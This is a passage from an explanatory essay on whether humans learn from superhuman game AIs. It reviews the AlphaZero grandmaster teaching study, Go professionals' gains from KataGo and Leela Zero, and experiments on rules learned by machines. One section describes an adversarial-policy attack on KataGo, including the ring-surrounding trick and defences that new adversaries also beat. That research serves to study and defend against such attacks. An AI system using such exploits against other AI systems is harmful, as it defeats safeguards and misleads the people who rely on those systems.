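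An extra direction isn't necessarily a concept, either. Schut and colleagues call the rank only an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, and it doesn't measure whether the extra directions help AlphaZero play well. AlphaZero's games could also have a higher rank and still lack some directions found in the human games.

### Four grandmasters and 52 puzzles

The four participants named in the preprint were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik, a former world champion, already knew AlphaZero's style, having co-authored McGrath's study and analysed AlphaZero's games for it. The 2019 book *Game Changer* had also described some of AlphaZero's tendencies, such as pushing the pawns near the edges of the board.

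The grandmasters worked at home in three phases. In the first, they had two hours to choose moves in a set of puzzles and write down their thoughts. In the second, they spent an hour on the same puzzles, now shown with AlphaZero's main line and some alternatives. They got no explanation in words and weren't told which puzzles shared a concept. In the third, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers had randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases.

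Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Schut and colleagues say each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, which apparently counts the first set twice because the second phase repeated it. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave mistaken reasons for the move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
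|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal version prints the last score as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 fits both its stated gain of 6 percentage points and the preprint's figure of 44%. In total, the players scored 13 of 52 (25%) before teaching and 24 of 52 (46%) after. These totals are summed from the players' individual scores, and the papers don't report them.

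If all the answers were independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the overall gain would run from 3 to 39 percentage points. That range is probably too narrow, because the 104 answers came from only four players, and each player's answers on the same concept are likely to be correlated. Grandmaster 1 supplied five of the eleven additional correct answers. The other three improved from 13 to 19 correct answers out of 40, and the same calculation for them gives an interval that includes zero.

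In Schut and colleagues' breakdown by concept, scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because even the most uniform gains that fit those counts would give about 0.32 by the usual formula. The average gain is still more than twice that, so the players probably did improve, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the error were 0.12. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

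### A concept learned and a concept missed

On one concept, a grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero instead moves it further along the same diagonal to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway.

White seems to have wasted a move, but the black pawn has left its original square near the king. In one line that follows, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

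Another puzzle for the same concept looks different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that keeps a black knight out and prepares to advance a pawn from in front of White's own king. The grandmaster also missed this move, but found two of the four new moves after seeing AlphaZero's lines. One was a bishop move that forces a black rook to keep defending a pawn before White starts play on the other side of the board. The other was a bishop move by Black that discourages White from advancing a pawn.

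Schut and colleagues say this player "may have learnt" the concept, but the result alone is weak evidence. Four puzzles were assigned to each phase at random, so if the player could have solved two of the eight without learning the concept, there was about a 21% chance (6 in 28) that both would fall in the last phase.

A different grandmaster's puzzles concerned playing for space when behind in material. In the first phase, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance near the king, but not the slow build-up that followed. In the last phase, AlphaZero advances a pawn on the far side of the board instead of trying to win back material. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because a rook move seemed to let Black keep the extra material. AlphaZero's calculations continue with the pawn advance and rate the rook as badly placed. The researchers conclude that the grandmaster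 did not learn the concept.

Both concepts are hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe the first as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses, but that could describe a lot of good chess. They admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common or what makes this a distinct concept for AlphaZero.

As a partial remedy, the researchers linked the new vectors to human-labelled concepts that tend to occur with them. The first concept was linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. These links carry some information, since a student network that learned one concept did better on linked concepts than on unlinked ones. But 29% of all possible links were present, so a link doesn't narrow down a concept's meaning much.

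The grandmasters' comments don't show whether they learned AlphaZero's concepts either. One called the bishop move to g5 "clever" and gave good reasons for it, including that the pawn on h6 would give White something to attack. That grandmaster understood the move, but a strong player can do so by reading the lines. In some comments, grandmasters described AlphaZero's ideas as new or unnatural, but one judged a solution "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

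### What agreement with AlphaZero measures

Players tend to agree more with a superhuman system when they improve for any reason, so a rise in these scores could come from learning AlphaZero's concepts, from other improvements in play, or from both.

The players could also have learned something general from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues observe that it gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A grandmaster who learned only those two habits in the second phase might score better on several of the concepts without having learned any of them. That would still be a gain from studying AlphaZero, and perhaps more useful to a professional player than learning the concepts.

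The players may instead have learned something about the test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second phase could have primed them to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. As a crude model, suppose each position offers four plausible moves and players pick one at random. The expected total would be 13 correct answers out of 52, the same as the actual total before teaching. If the second phase taught players only that the most natural of the four moves is always wrong in these puzzles, the expected total would rise to about 17. Ruling out two natural moves would raise it to 26, slightly more than the actual total of 24 after teaching.

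The researchers reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas, so priming should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is fair, but a grandmaster in a normal game doesn't know whether the position contains a surprise. The researchers had chosen these puzzles because even a strong version of AlphaZero preferred another move, so anyone who noticed the pattern would have had good reason to distrust the obvious choice.

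The scores can also understate learning. In the last phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as wrong. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, argues that players often know a concept and recognise it in a position but miss a critical move when calculating. The player who rejected the pawn advance because of Black's rook move may be an example.

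Sometimes the player reasonably disagreed with AlphaZero. In one endgame, AlphaZero chose a move that forces a draw. The grandmaster pointed out that other moves also draw but give the opponent a chance to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero had trained against itself, so it was not trained to prefer positions where a human opponent might make a mistake. Schut and colleagues also did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, because they wanted to keep interesting strategic positions, so a player's equally good move could be marked wrong.

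The most important gap is that neither the preprint nor the main text of the journal article reports a comparison group of grandmasters. For the student networks, the researchers had trained a comparison group on random positions, so they could separate learning a concept from general improvement. Each grandmaster also studied a different set of concepts, so we can't compare a player who was taught a concept with one who took the same test without the teaching.

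The scores are therefore compatible with the grandmasters having acquired some of AlphaZero's concepts, but they fit general improvement about as well.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would teach different concepts to different groups and give everyone the same tests. One group of strong players would study prototypes of concept A, and another prototypes of concept B. A third would study AlphaZero positions that are just as difficult and surprising but share no particular concept. All three would then solve new puzzles on A, new puzzles on B and unrelated puzzles.

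If people learn specific concepts, the first group should improve most on A and the second most on B. If they mainly learn AlphaZero's general style, or that the obvious move is usually wrong, all three groups should improve by similar amounts on everything. The examiners should also use the two-answer test described earlier, with a stronger engine judging the move each player thinks best, so that a player gets credit for a good alternative.

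This experiment would need far more people. Suppose the group that studied A solved 45% of the new A puzzles and another group solved 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 160 answers from each group, or 40 players per group answering four puzzles each, even if all the answers were independent. There aren't enough elite grandmasters with time to spare. Schut and colleagues chose elite players because they suspected that only the strongest players could learn concepts unique to AlphaZero. Weaker masters could take part in this experiment, since the concept only has to be new to them, though they might need more help than a few worked puzzles.

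Even a clear advantage on A wouldn't prove that players had learned the concept the vector represents. They might have learned some other regularity in the A prototypes, one that AlphaZero doesn't use. To test this, researchers could remove the vector's contribution from the network's activations and see where the preferred move changes. They could then compare the players' improvement on two sets of equally surprising moves, one that depends on the vector and one that doesn't. If the improvement were concentrated in the first set, it would be much more likely that the players had learned the vector's concept.

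AlphaZero's code is proprietary, but outside researchers could try this on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. Much recent work has examined Leela's network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) investigates how the network takes future moves into account without running a search, partly by swapping activations between a position and an altered copy. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) break Leela's computation into simpler parts, follow particular tactical considerations through them, and intervene on the parts to test what they do. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions a study of one small component that suppresses aimless knight moves in another chess network, Maia-3.

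Finding a sensible procedure in a network doesn't guarantee that the procedure determines the network's move. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a chess network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. In positions where this happens, a player who had learned to look ahead as the network does would choose a different move from the network, and a test based on agreement with the network's moves would mark the player wrong.

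## What have Go players gained from superhuman programs?

Professional Go players have learned from superhuman programs on a far larger scale than the four grandmasters did, and without anyone looking inside a network for them. Since 2017 they have been able to run such programs themselves and check any position. The program lists a few candidate moves, estimates the chance of winning after each, and shows a likely continuation, but gives no reasons. Archives hold the moves of all major games from recent decades, so researchers can compare how professionals played before and after the programs became available.

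### Better moves after decades of little change

The main studies score a move by how much it lowers the player's chance of winning, in a program's estimation:

loss = P(win after the program's choice) − P(win after the player's move)

If the program estimates Black's chance of winning at 52% after the program's preferred move and 49.5% after the move Black played, the loss is 2.5 percentage points.

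Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, drawn from up to the first 60 moves of each game (*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, 2023). The quality of their moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

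Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used Leela Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaGo's successors, to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. They compared games before and after February 2017, when an update to an earlier program, Leela, gave the public what they regard as the first program stronger than the best professionals. Before that date, players lost an average of 2.47 points per move. Afterwards the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. Crazy Stone, a much weaker program released in 2015, had brought no such improvement, so having another computer to practise with was probably not enough to improve play.

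Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than older players, although the two groups had followed similar trends before 2017. A program scores the moves in these studies, so results against other people are a more independent check. The younger players' win rate against older opponents rose from 53.1% in 2015–2016 to 58.5% in 2017–2019. After adjusting for rank and other factors, Choi and colleagues estimated the younger players' extra gain at 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of that gain. The rest may have come from later in the game, or from something other than programs.

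Nobody has records of how much each player trained with a program, so age serves as a rough stand-in. Military service in South Korea provides a better comparison.

### Professionals in the army

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, compared Korean professional Go players who were in the army for at least six months when superhuman programs became available with those who were not. South Korean men have to serve in the armed forces for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. While serving, professional players can enter at most one tournament a month, and they have neither the time nor the powerful computer needed to study seriously with a program. The data covered 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020.

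The soldiers' moves did not improve significantly over the period. After Leela Zero came out in October 2017, the average loss in the first 50 moves fell by 0.28 points more among players with access than among soldiers (standard error 0.094, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.09 to 0.46).

Army life might have held the soldiers back for other reasons. Shin, Kim and Kim checked this by looking at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and found no significant effect of service on the quality of their moves. This is some evidence against other reasons, but the standard error was 0.09, so they could easily have missed an effect half as large as the later difference. The soldiers were also cut off from colleagues who had been studying with programs. Some of the 0.28 points may therefore reflect what players taught one another, which would still be a gain from the programs,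 but a less direct one.

### Seeing the games and seeing the evaluations

In the same study, professionals' moves hardly improved between March 2016 and October 2017, when they could review AlphaGo's games, including 50 that it played against itself, but not its evaluations. The difference between soldiers and other players in that period was indistinguishable from zero. The clear gains came once players had tools that showed a program's candidate moves, win probabilities and expected replies.

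Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that professionals learned from the programs' "reasoning processes" and could not learn much from their actions alone. This is plausible, but calling a win probability "reasoning" is an overstatement. A player who sees that a move lowers the win probability by 20 percentage points knows that it is bad but still has to work out why.

The comparison also changes several things at once. AlphaGo's published games were few and covered only positions that AlphaGo and its opponents had chosen. With Leela Zero, a player could load a game she had lost, try the move she wished she had played, and see how the program would respond, and she could do this thousands of times. The advantage might come from the evaluations, the amount of material, or the ability to explore her own mistakes. Some of the later improvement might also be a delayed benefit of AlphaGo's games, since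 Choi and colleagues estimate that the gain was only 0.22 points in the first quarter after Leela's release and grew by about 0.12 points each quarter. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving two groups the same program games, one with evaluations and one without.

Professionals value the programs' evaluations. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, said that players used to replay a game together and argue about which move had lost it, but that programs had made this "almost meaningless".

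### Memorised moves and better judgement

A player can lower her average loss by memorising what a program plays, by learning a principle that applies in many positions, or by becoming more willing to try unfamiliar moves. If the improvement continues late into the game, memorisation is less likely to explain all of it, because play eventually departs from memorised sequences.

Players have improved mainly in the early part of the game. In the 2020 study, the gains fell within the first 50 moves, and play from move 51 to move 140 was no better than before AlphaGo. Choi and colleagues found that the young players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 over the first 180. Those figures imply an advantage of about 0.02 points per move from move 31 to move 180.

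This looks like memorisation, but players could also have learned general principles that help more in the opening, when there is too little on the board to calculate. By the middle of a game, the stones are in contact and the best move depends on long, exact calculation specific to the position, which people can't learn from a program.

Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the improvement. They first removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before, so the players could hardly have memorised the right answer. Finally, they found improvement in the moves that players made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line.

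These tests rule out the simplest form of memorisation, in which players recite the program's best line from the first move, but they don't rule out subtler forms. A player may have memorised the program's second choice, or a move that a different program prefers, and neither would match KataGo's first choice. Players also have good reason to prepare replies to common departures from the preferred line, because opponents often depart from it. And a board position that is new as a whole can contain a corner position the player already knows.

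Much of Go's opening theory consists of *joseki*, standard exchanges in one corner that leave both players with a fair result. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, traced how professionals' use of these changed between 2003 and 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The pattern that became the most popular after 2017 had almost never appeared before, and its share rose to 18.7%. Most of the previously popular patterns quickly disappeared. Players also spent less time on the standard patterns and more on later stages of the game, which suggests that they had prepared the patterns in advance.

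So players almost certainly memorised some sequences. The evidence that they also gained better judgement comes mainly from their novel moves. For each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence unseen in any earlier game. After the superhuman programs arrived, this move tended to come sooner, although a growing archive should have pushed it later. It also became much better:

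| | Quality of the first novel move compared with other moves |
|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0.61 points worse |
| After superhuman programs | 0.09 points worse |

The figures control for the player and the stage of the game. Professionals' play used to suffer when they departed from known moves, and now it suffers very little.

A move can be new to the human record and still come from a program, so Shin and colleagues generated 600,000 moves of a program playing itself, added them to the archive as if they predated AlphaGo's match, and identified the novel moves again. The rise in novelty hardly changed. That is good evidence against simple copying, but 600,000 moves amount to only 10,000 openings of 60 moves, and professionals could have explored many more lines in private. The rise also persisted when Shin and colleagues counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's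 choice.

Together, the results suggest that professionals memorized a set of corner sequences, and probably also became better at judging unfamiliar openings and less afraid to play them. This fits Zhou Ruiyang's remark that AlphaGo made players feel freer. We can't tell from game records whether the players' new judgement resembles anything in a program's network.

### New ideas and less variety

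Professionals were playing new moves earlier, yet their choice of corner patterns narrowed. In the years before 2017, the four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13% of all those played. Afterwards they made up as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also report the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration that economists use for markets:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is the share of one pattern. If players used n patterns equally often, H would be 1/n. The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

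The two findings are compatible because players can concentrate on a few patterns in each corner and still combine them into new whole-board positions. Twenty patterns in each of the four corners would allow 160,000 combinations.

The strongest players converged most on the same patterns. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those that the top tenth of professionals played, and 52.6% of those that the bottom tenth played. Choi and colleagues argue that top players are better able to understand why a program's suggestion works. They may be right, but using a pattern is weak evidence of understanding it. Top players may spend more time with programs, or have more to lose by playing a pattern that their opponents know is slightly inferior. The earlier study by Choi's team also found that move quality had improved a little more in the bottom tiers than in the top one.

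Go players deferred to authority long before computers could play well. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives an example from 1996, when Go Seigen, one of the best players of the 20th century, criticised the eighth move of a particular opening. Professionals soon stopped playing the move, although it had been popular and had a respectable win rate.

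Beheim analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that superhuman programs had disturbed opening moves only modestly and briefly. The early 20th century, when new openings multiplied, and the Cold War, when variety fell, stand out as distinct eras. This seems to conflict with the upheaval that Choi and colleagues describe, but much of the difference probably comes from what they measured. A program can transform how people play out a corner without changing where they put their first stones, and Beheim concentrates on the first two moves of the game, while Choi and colleagues concentrate on eight moves in a corner.

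Beheim's long-term analysis also suggests another cause for the recent loss of variety. The network of players has changed from many small groups into a few large ones, and people who all play one another may come to play alike. This could explain part of the decline, but it explains less well why the concentration of corner patterns, stable for about 15 years, jumped just after strong programs became public.

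### How an algorithm's solution got lost

Players who adopt a machine's idea may not keep it once they are learning from each other. In the path-finding experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, described earlier, an algorithm was second in a chain of eight players, and its advantage faded.

Each step between two nodes of a network changed the player's score by −100, −20, 20 or 140 points. The researchers built 800 networks and ran two chains on each, one with the algorithm and one with only people. In half the networks, the usual human reluctance to accept a large early loss lowered the score. On these, the person immediately after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the person in the same place in an all-human chain (95% confidence interval 15 to 46). The next person scored 13 points more, which could have been chance, and people from the fifth place on had no advantage.

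People in this experiment could pass on improvements. In the all-human chains, scores on the same networks rose by about 4 points from one player to the next. But when paths had equal scores, people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from another person. They didn't know which they were watching, so this can't have been prejudice against machines. They also copied fewer moves from human paths that contained large losses. Steps that looked bad put them off, even when the total was good. A little of the solution was lost with each copy, and people filled the gaps with their own habits.

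A Go professional is in a better position than these participants, who had 15 seconds to enter a path and never saw the same network twice, so they had little chance to learn why an early loss was worth taking. The algorithm was also no better than a person overall, because the researchers had tuned it to human strength to study the effect of its different bias. It appeared only once, whereas a professional can go back to the program every day. In a simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, chains that mixed people and algorithms throughout could sustain the improvement. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), a later preregistered experiment with a machine player, reports that human populations can also preserve what a machine discovers. The fading of the improvement in the earlier experiment therefore seems to result from its conditions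 rather than from a general rule about people and machines.

### Chess players had less to gain

Chess players have trained with computers for much longer. Chess computers reached Western Europe from 1977 but the Soviet Union only from 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka, whose work Choi and colleagues summarise, used this gap to study their effect and found that players with access improved more, as long as they were weaker than the machine. These early computers were much weaker than the best humans. They helped mainly by giving practice to people who lacked good opponents, which requires no superhuman knowledge.

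At the top of the game, the evidence for a gain from the newest programs is thin. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, examined more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players, following the top 20 from 1985 to 2021 along with other groups. The players' moves improved steadily over the four decades, with no sudden jump for most of them. Only the youngest top players made marked gains in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. Engines based on neural networks, which followed AlphaZero in the late 2010s, had no significant effect on the best players, "at least, not yet". (One passage in the paper's background section claims the opposite, that these engines did bring a marked improvement, but the abstract presents the lack of an effect as a surprising result.)

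The contrast with Go makes sense because chess professionals had been studying with superhuman engines for over a decade when AlphaZero appeared, which left it fewer of their mistakes to correct. Go professionals went almost directly from programs they could easily beat to superhuman ones.

Players may have learned something even if the average quality of their moves didn't change. Magnus Carlsen, then world chess champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". A new style can win games by taking opponents into positions they dislike, even if the player's moves are no better on average.

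### An amateur beats KataGo

In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player from the United States, won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo, without computer help during play. He used a trick he had learned from another program, and was still not a better Go player than the professionals, who lose to KataGo.

Pelrine was one of the researchers who had trained that program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned whatever made KataGo lose. It eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

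A Go player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring. Pelrine learned the plan by studying the adversary's games and carried it out himself. The same approach worked against Leela Zero.

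Pelrine had learned something from the adversary's games that KataGo lacked, even though KataGo was superhuman. A reasonably experienced human notices when a large ring of stones is running out of adjacent empty points, but KataGo often failed to detect this. In the terms of the earlier table, Pelrine could predict KataGo's mistakes without getting better at Go in general, because a human opponent would see the threat and rescue the stones. He did not need to know what in KataGo's network caused the error, because the adversary's games showed him which positions led to it.

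KataGo and Leela Zero misjudge some positions, which could also affect the studies that use them to judge human moves. The effect on the results is probably small, because those studies look mostly at openings and these rings take many moves to build.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks again involved surrounding a ring.

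## Do people learn more when the machine's knowledge is written as rules?

Unlike KataGo, some learning programs output what they have learned as rules. Anyone can read such a rule directly, without using a concept vector to guess what the program has learned, then show it to a learner and check whether she follows it.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed three criteria for learning programs in 1988. As Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, explain them, a program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules in logic. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must teach its hypothesis to a person, who then does better than she would have done by studying the data alone. Later researchers turned this into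 a difference between two randomly chosen groups:

effect = (mean score after studying the machine's explanation) − (mean score after studying the examples alone)

*Learning to Play* (2026) places AlphaGo, along with most modern machine learning, at the weak level. The improvement in professional Go since 2017 shows that people can gain a great deal from programs at that level. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central objective for AI systems that do research, because it makes the quality of an explanation measurable. But Michie's criterion measures only how much the learner improves at the task, so it doesn't show whether the learner is using the machine's rule.

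### Perfect answers without rules

Chess endgame tables are an extreme case of a machine that gives the right answers but contains no concepts for people to learn. A table lists every possible position with a given set of pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook. A program builds the table by working backwards from every checkmate. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach checkmate or a position already marked as lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move gives the opponent a won position. It repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. Tables now cover all endings with up to seven pieces. They record each position's result and the number of moves to a goal such as checkmate, but no concepts such as an exposed king or a badly placed knight.

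In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with queen against rook when the defender's moves came from a table built by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He had 50 moves, the limit in the rules of chess, and failed from a position that can be won in 31 with perfect play. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position and captured the rook on the 50th move. He had presumably worked out some guidelines of his own, since the table contained none.

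Thompson's 1983 table for two bishops against a knight showed that the bishops generally win if the 50-move limit is ignored, which overturned what endgame theory had taught. Players could learn this result quickly, but learning how to win was much harder. Between 1992 and 1995, the English grandmaster John Nunn published three books that drew on tables for more than twenty kinds of ending. He simplified the theory himself so that players could use it at the board, and used the tables to check his work.

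Researchers have also tried using programs to extract rules from chess endgames. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that early programs learned decision trees, which classify a position through a series of questions about the board. The trees were so complicated that chess experts had difficulty understanding them. A later program limited each definition to about seven clauses, based on a well-known estimate of human short-term memory, but it learned optimal play only for positions very close to the end of the game. So a machine's knowledge can be fully written out and still be of little use to an expert.

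### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues ran what they call the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. Their program, Metagol, does inductive logic programming. Given background facts and examples, it searches for rules that imply all the positive examples and none of the negative.

The participants were 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who knew logic and the programming language Prolog. They had to work out which pairs of substances in an invented chemistry reacted by giving off heat. The rule was the relation between grandparent and grandchild, disguised with made-up names. One group of 22 students first tried to find the rule from the examples that Metagol had used, and only one succeeded. The other 21 in that group then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test with new cases. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on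 a similar test.

The second group, of 21 students, did an unrelated task and then saw the rules straight away. They averaged 4.33, which is 2.57 points above the first group's unaided score, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 4.0 for the gain. This comparison removes the effect of practice.

That is a large effect, though it probably overstates what the students learned. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held between two given things, so guessing on those alone would have scored 2.5 on average. The unaided average of 1.76 suggests that many students gave up on some questions, and part of the later gain may have come from students being more willing to answer. The rule was also one that everybody knows under another name, and the students lacked it only because the researchers had disguised it.

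The paper's other experiment suggests that this familiarity matters. In it, 78 students received rules for four family relations, in some cases with meaningless names in place of "father" and "mother", and had to apply each rule and say what it meant. For the grandparent rule, students who named the relation correctly averaged 6.56 out of 7, against 5.04 for those who named it wrongly. For the ancestor rule, the averages were 5.75 and 3.08, and fewer than half the students could name the relation.

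The ancestor rule is short but recursive, so it refers to itself. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. In the experiment's family tree, Jake has two children, Alice and John, and Sam is John's grandson. Someone who applies the rule mechanically to check whether Jake is Sam's ancestor may search through Alice's four descendants without finding Sam, then have to remember where to resume and start again with John. Someone who recognises the rule as "ancestor" can just trace the line up from Sam.

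Students in a pilot study wrote names beside the rules before answering, without being asked, presumably because it made the questions easier. Students who were better at applying a rule may also have found it easier to name. If recognizing a rule did help, then some of the best learners had replaced Metagol's procedure with a concept of their own that gives the same answers.

### When a correct rule helps and when it harms

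Ai and colleagues tested rules from a program that learned to win at noughts and crosses. The rules depend on the idea of a *pair*, which is two marks by one player in a line whose third square is empty.

In this example, the squares are numbered 1 to 9, from left to right and top to bottom. X has squares 1 and 7, O has 2 and 4, and it is X's turn. The learned rule for winning in two moves is to play so that you have exactly two pairs and your opponent has none. If X plays 9, X has pairs in the lines 7–8–9 and 1–5–9. O has no pair, so O cannot win on the next turn and can block only one of X's pairs.

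An earlier program, MIGO, learned a rule for the same task without using pairs. Under its rule, X's move is good if O cannot win immediately and every reply by O leaves X a winning move. To check square 9, a person has to imagine O's mark in each of the four empty squares and find a win for X each time. X has five possible moves, so checking them all means considering 20 positions. Square 9 is a good move under both rules, but counting pairs takes much less work.

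Remembering only half of the pair rule can be worse than not knowing it at all. Suppose X has squares 1 and 9, and O has 2 and 5. Someone playing X who remembers only "make two pairs" will choose 7, which makes pairs on 1–4–7 and 7–8–9. O then wins down the middle column by playing 8. A player who had never heard of the rule might well have seen the threat and blocked it.

The rule for winning in three moves contains the two-move rule. To follow it, a player makes exactly one pair, chosen so that the opponent's block leaves the player with no pairs but able to win in two moves. With X on 1 and O on 2, X plays 7, O has to block at 4, and X is in the position from the first example. The rule is correct, but to use it a player has to imagine three moves in a row and count pairs four times.

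Most adults already play noughts and crosses well, and three trials with the ordinary game showed no consistent effect of explanations. So Ai and colleagues disguised it as the Island Game, in which a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three of the same resource. They recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose starting scores were in the middle range, 29 in each group. Everyone learned what a pair is, answered 15 questions, saw the correct choice in nine training examples, and answered 15 more. During training, one group also saw text and pictures generated from the program's rules.

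| Position | What the rule offers | Result for the group that saw the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | No shortcut | No detectable benefit |
| Win in two moves | Counting pairs replaces checking replies | Better than the self-taught group (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | A shortcut, but a long one | Worse after the lesson (p = 0.005) |

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Because three kinds of position were tested, a cautious significance threshold would be about 0.017 (0.05 divided by three), and only the harm has a p-value below it. A separate sample of students was too small to be conclusive.

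Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. A rule helps only if it is simple enough to learn and applying it takes less work than solving the problem without it. They estimate the work by adding up the symbols a program handles as it runs. A board counts as 10, for its nine squares and a name, and finding one legal move counts as 34. The rule for winning in one move saves no work on this measure, which would explain why it didn't help.

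To estimate how hard a rule is to learn, they count the possible rules of the same length. If rules have n clauses, built from p basic terms with at most j conditions each, following m templates, the number is

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

With m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, there are about a million possible rules of four clauses. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses when fully written out, and there are about 34 billion possible rules of that length. On this account, people learn only part of such a rule and then make mistakes when they apply that part.

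This explanation is plausible, and the half-remembered pair rule shows how it could happen. But the researchers estimated how many clauses people can manage (two for the online sample, four for the students) from participants' written descriptions of their strategies in the same study, so the account fits these results partly by construction. It would be more convincing if it predicted in advance which rules would do harm in a different game.

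Those written descriptions also show that people can choose the right move without being able to describe the rule well. Nobody in either group clearly explained how to win in three moves, yet the students who had seen the rules chose correctly in 14 of the 19 three-move cases they described. In one case, the researchers had a program infer a rule from a participant's move. It produced a rule to stop the opponent from taking a certain island, although the participant could have won immediately on another. Many rules fit a single move, so this is weak evidence about that participant. But researchers could use this method to compare a learner's rule with the machine's when both are in the same language.

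### Sorters who found another method

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) made that kind of comparison on a larger scale. Participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance scale that compared two at a time. The machine used merge sort, which sorts small groups and then merges them by repeatedly taking the lighter of the two front items.

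The analysis covered 79 people in four groups. Two groups learned merging before sorting, and the other two learned sorting first. One group in each pair also saw explanations generated from the machine's rule for merging. Nobody saw a rule for sorting as a whole. The explanations made no detectable difference to scores on either task, but learning merging first improved sorting scores (p = 0.001).

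The researchers had expected no benefit for merging, because the rule gave people no shortcut beyond what they would do anyway. But each group had only about 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

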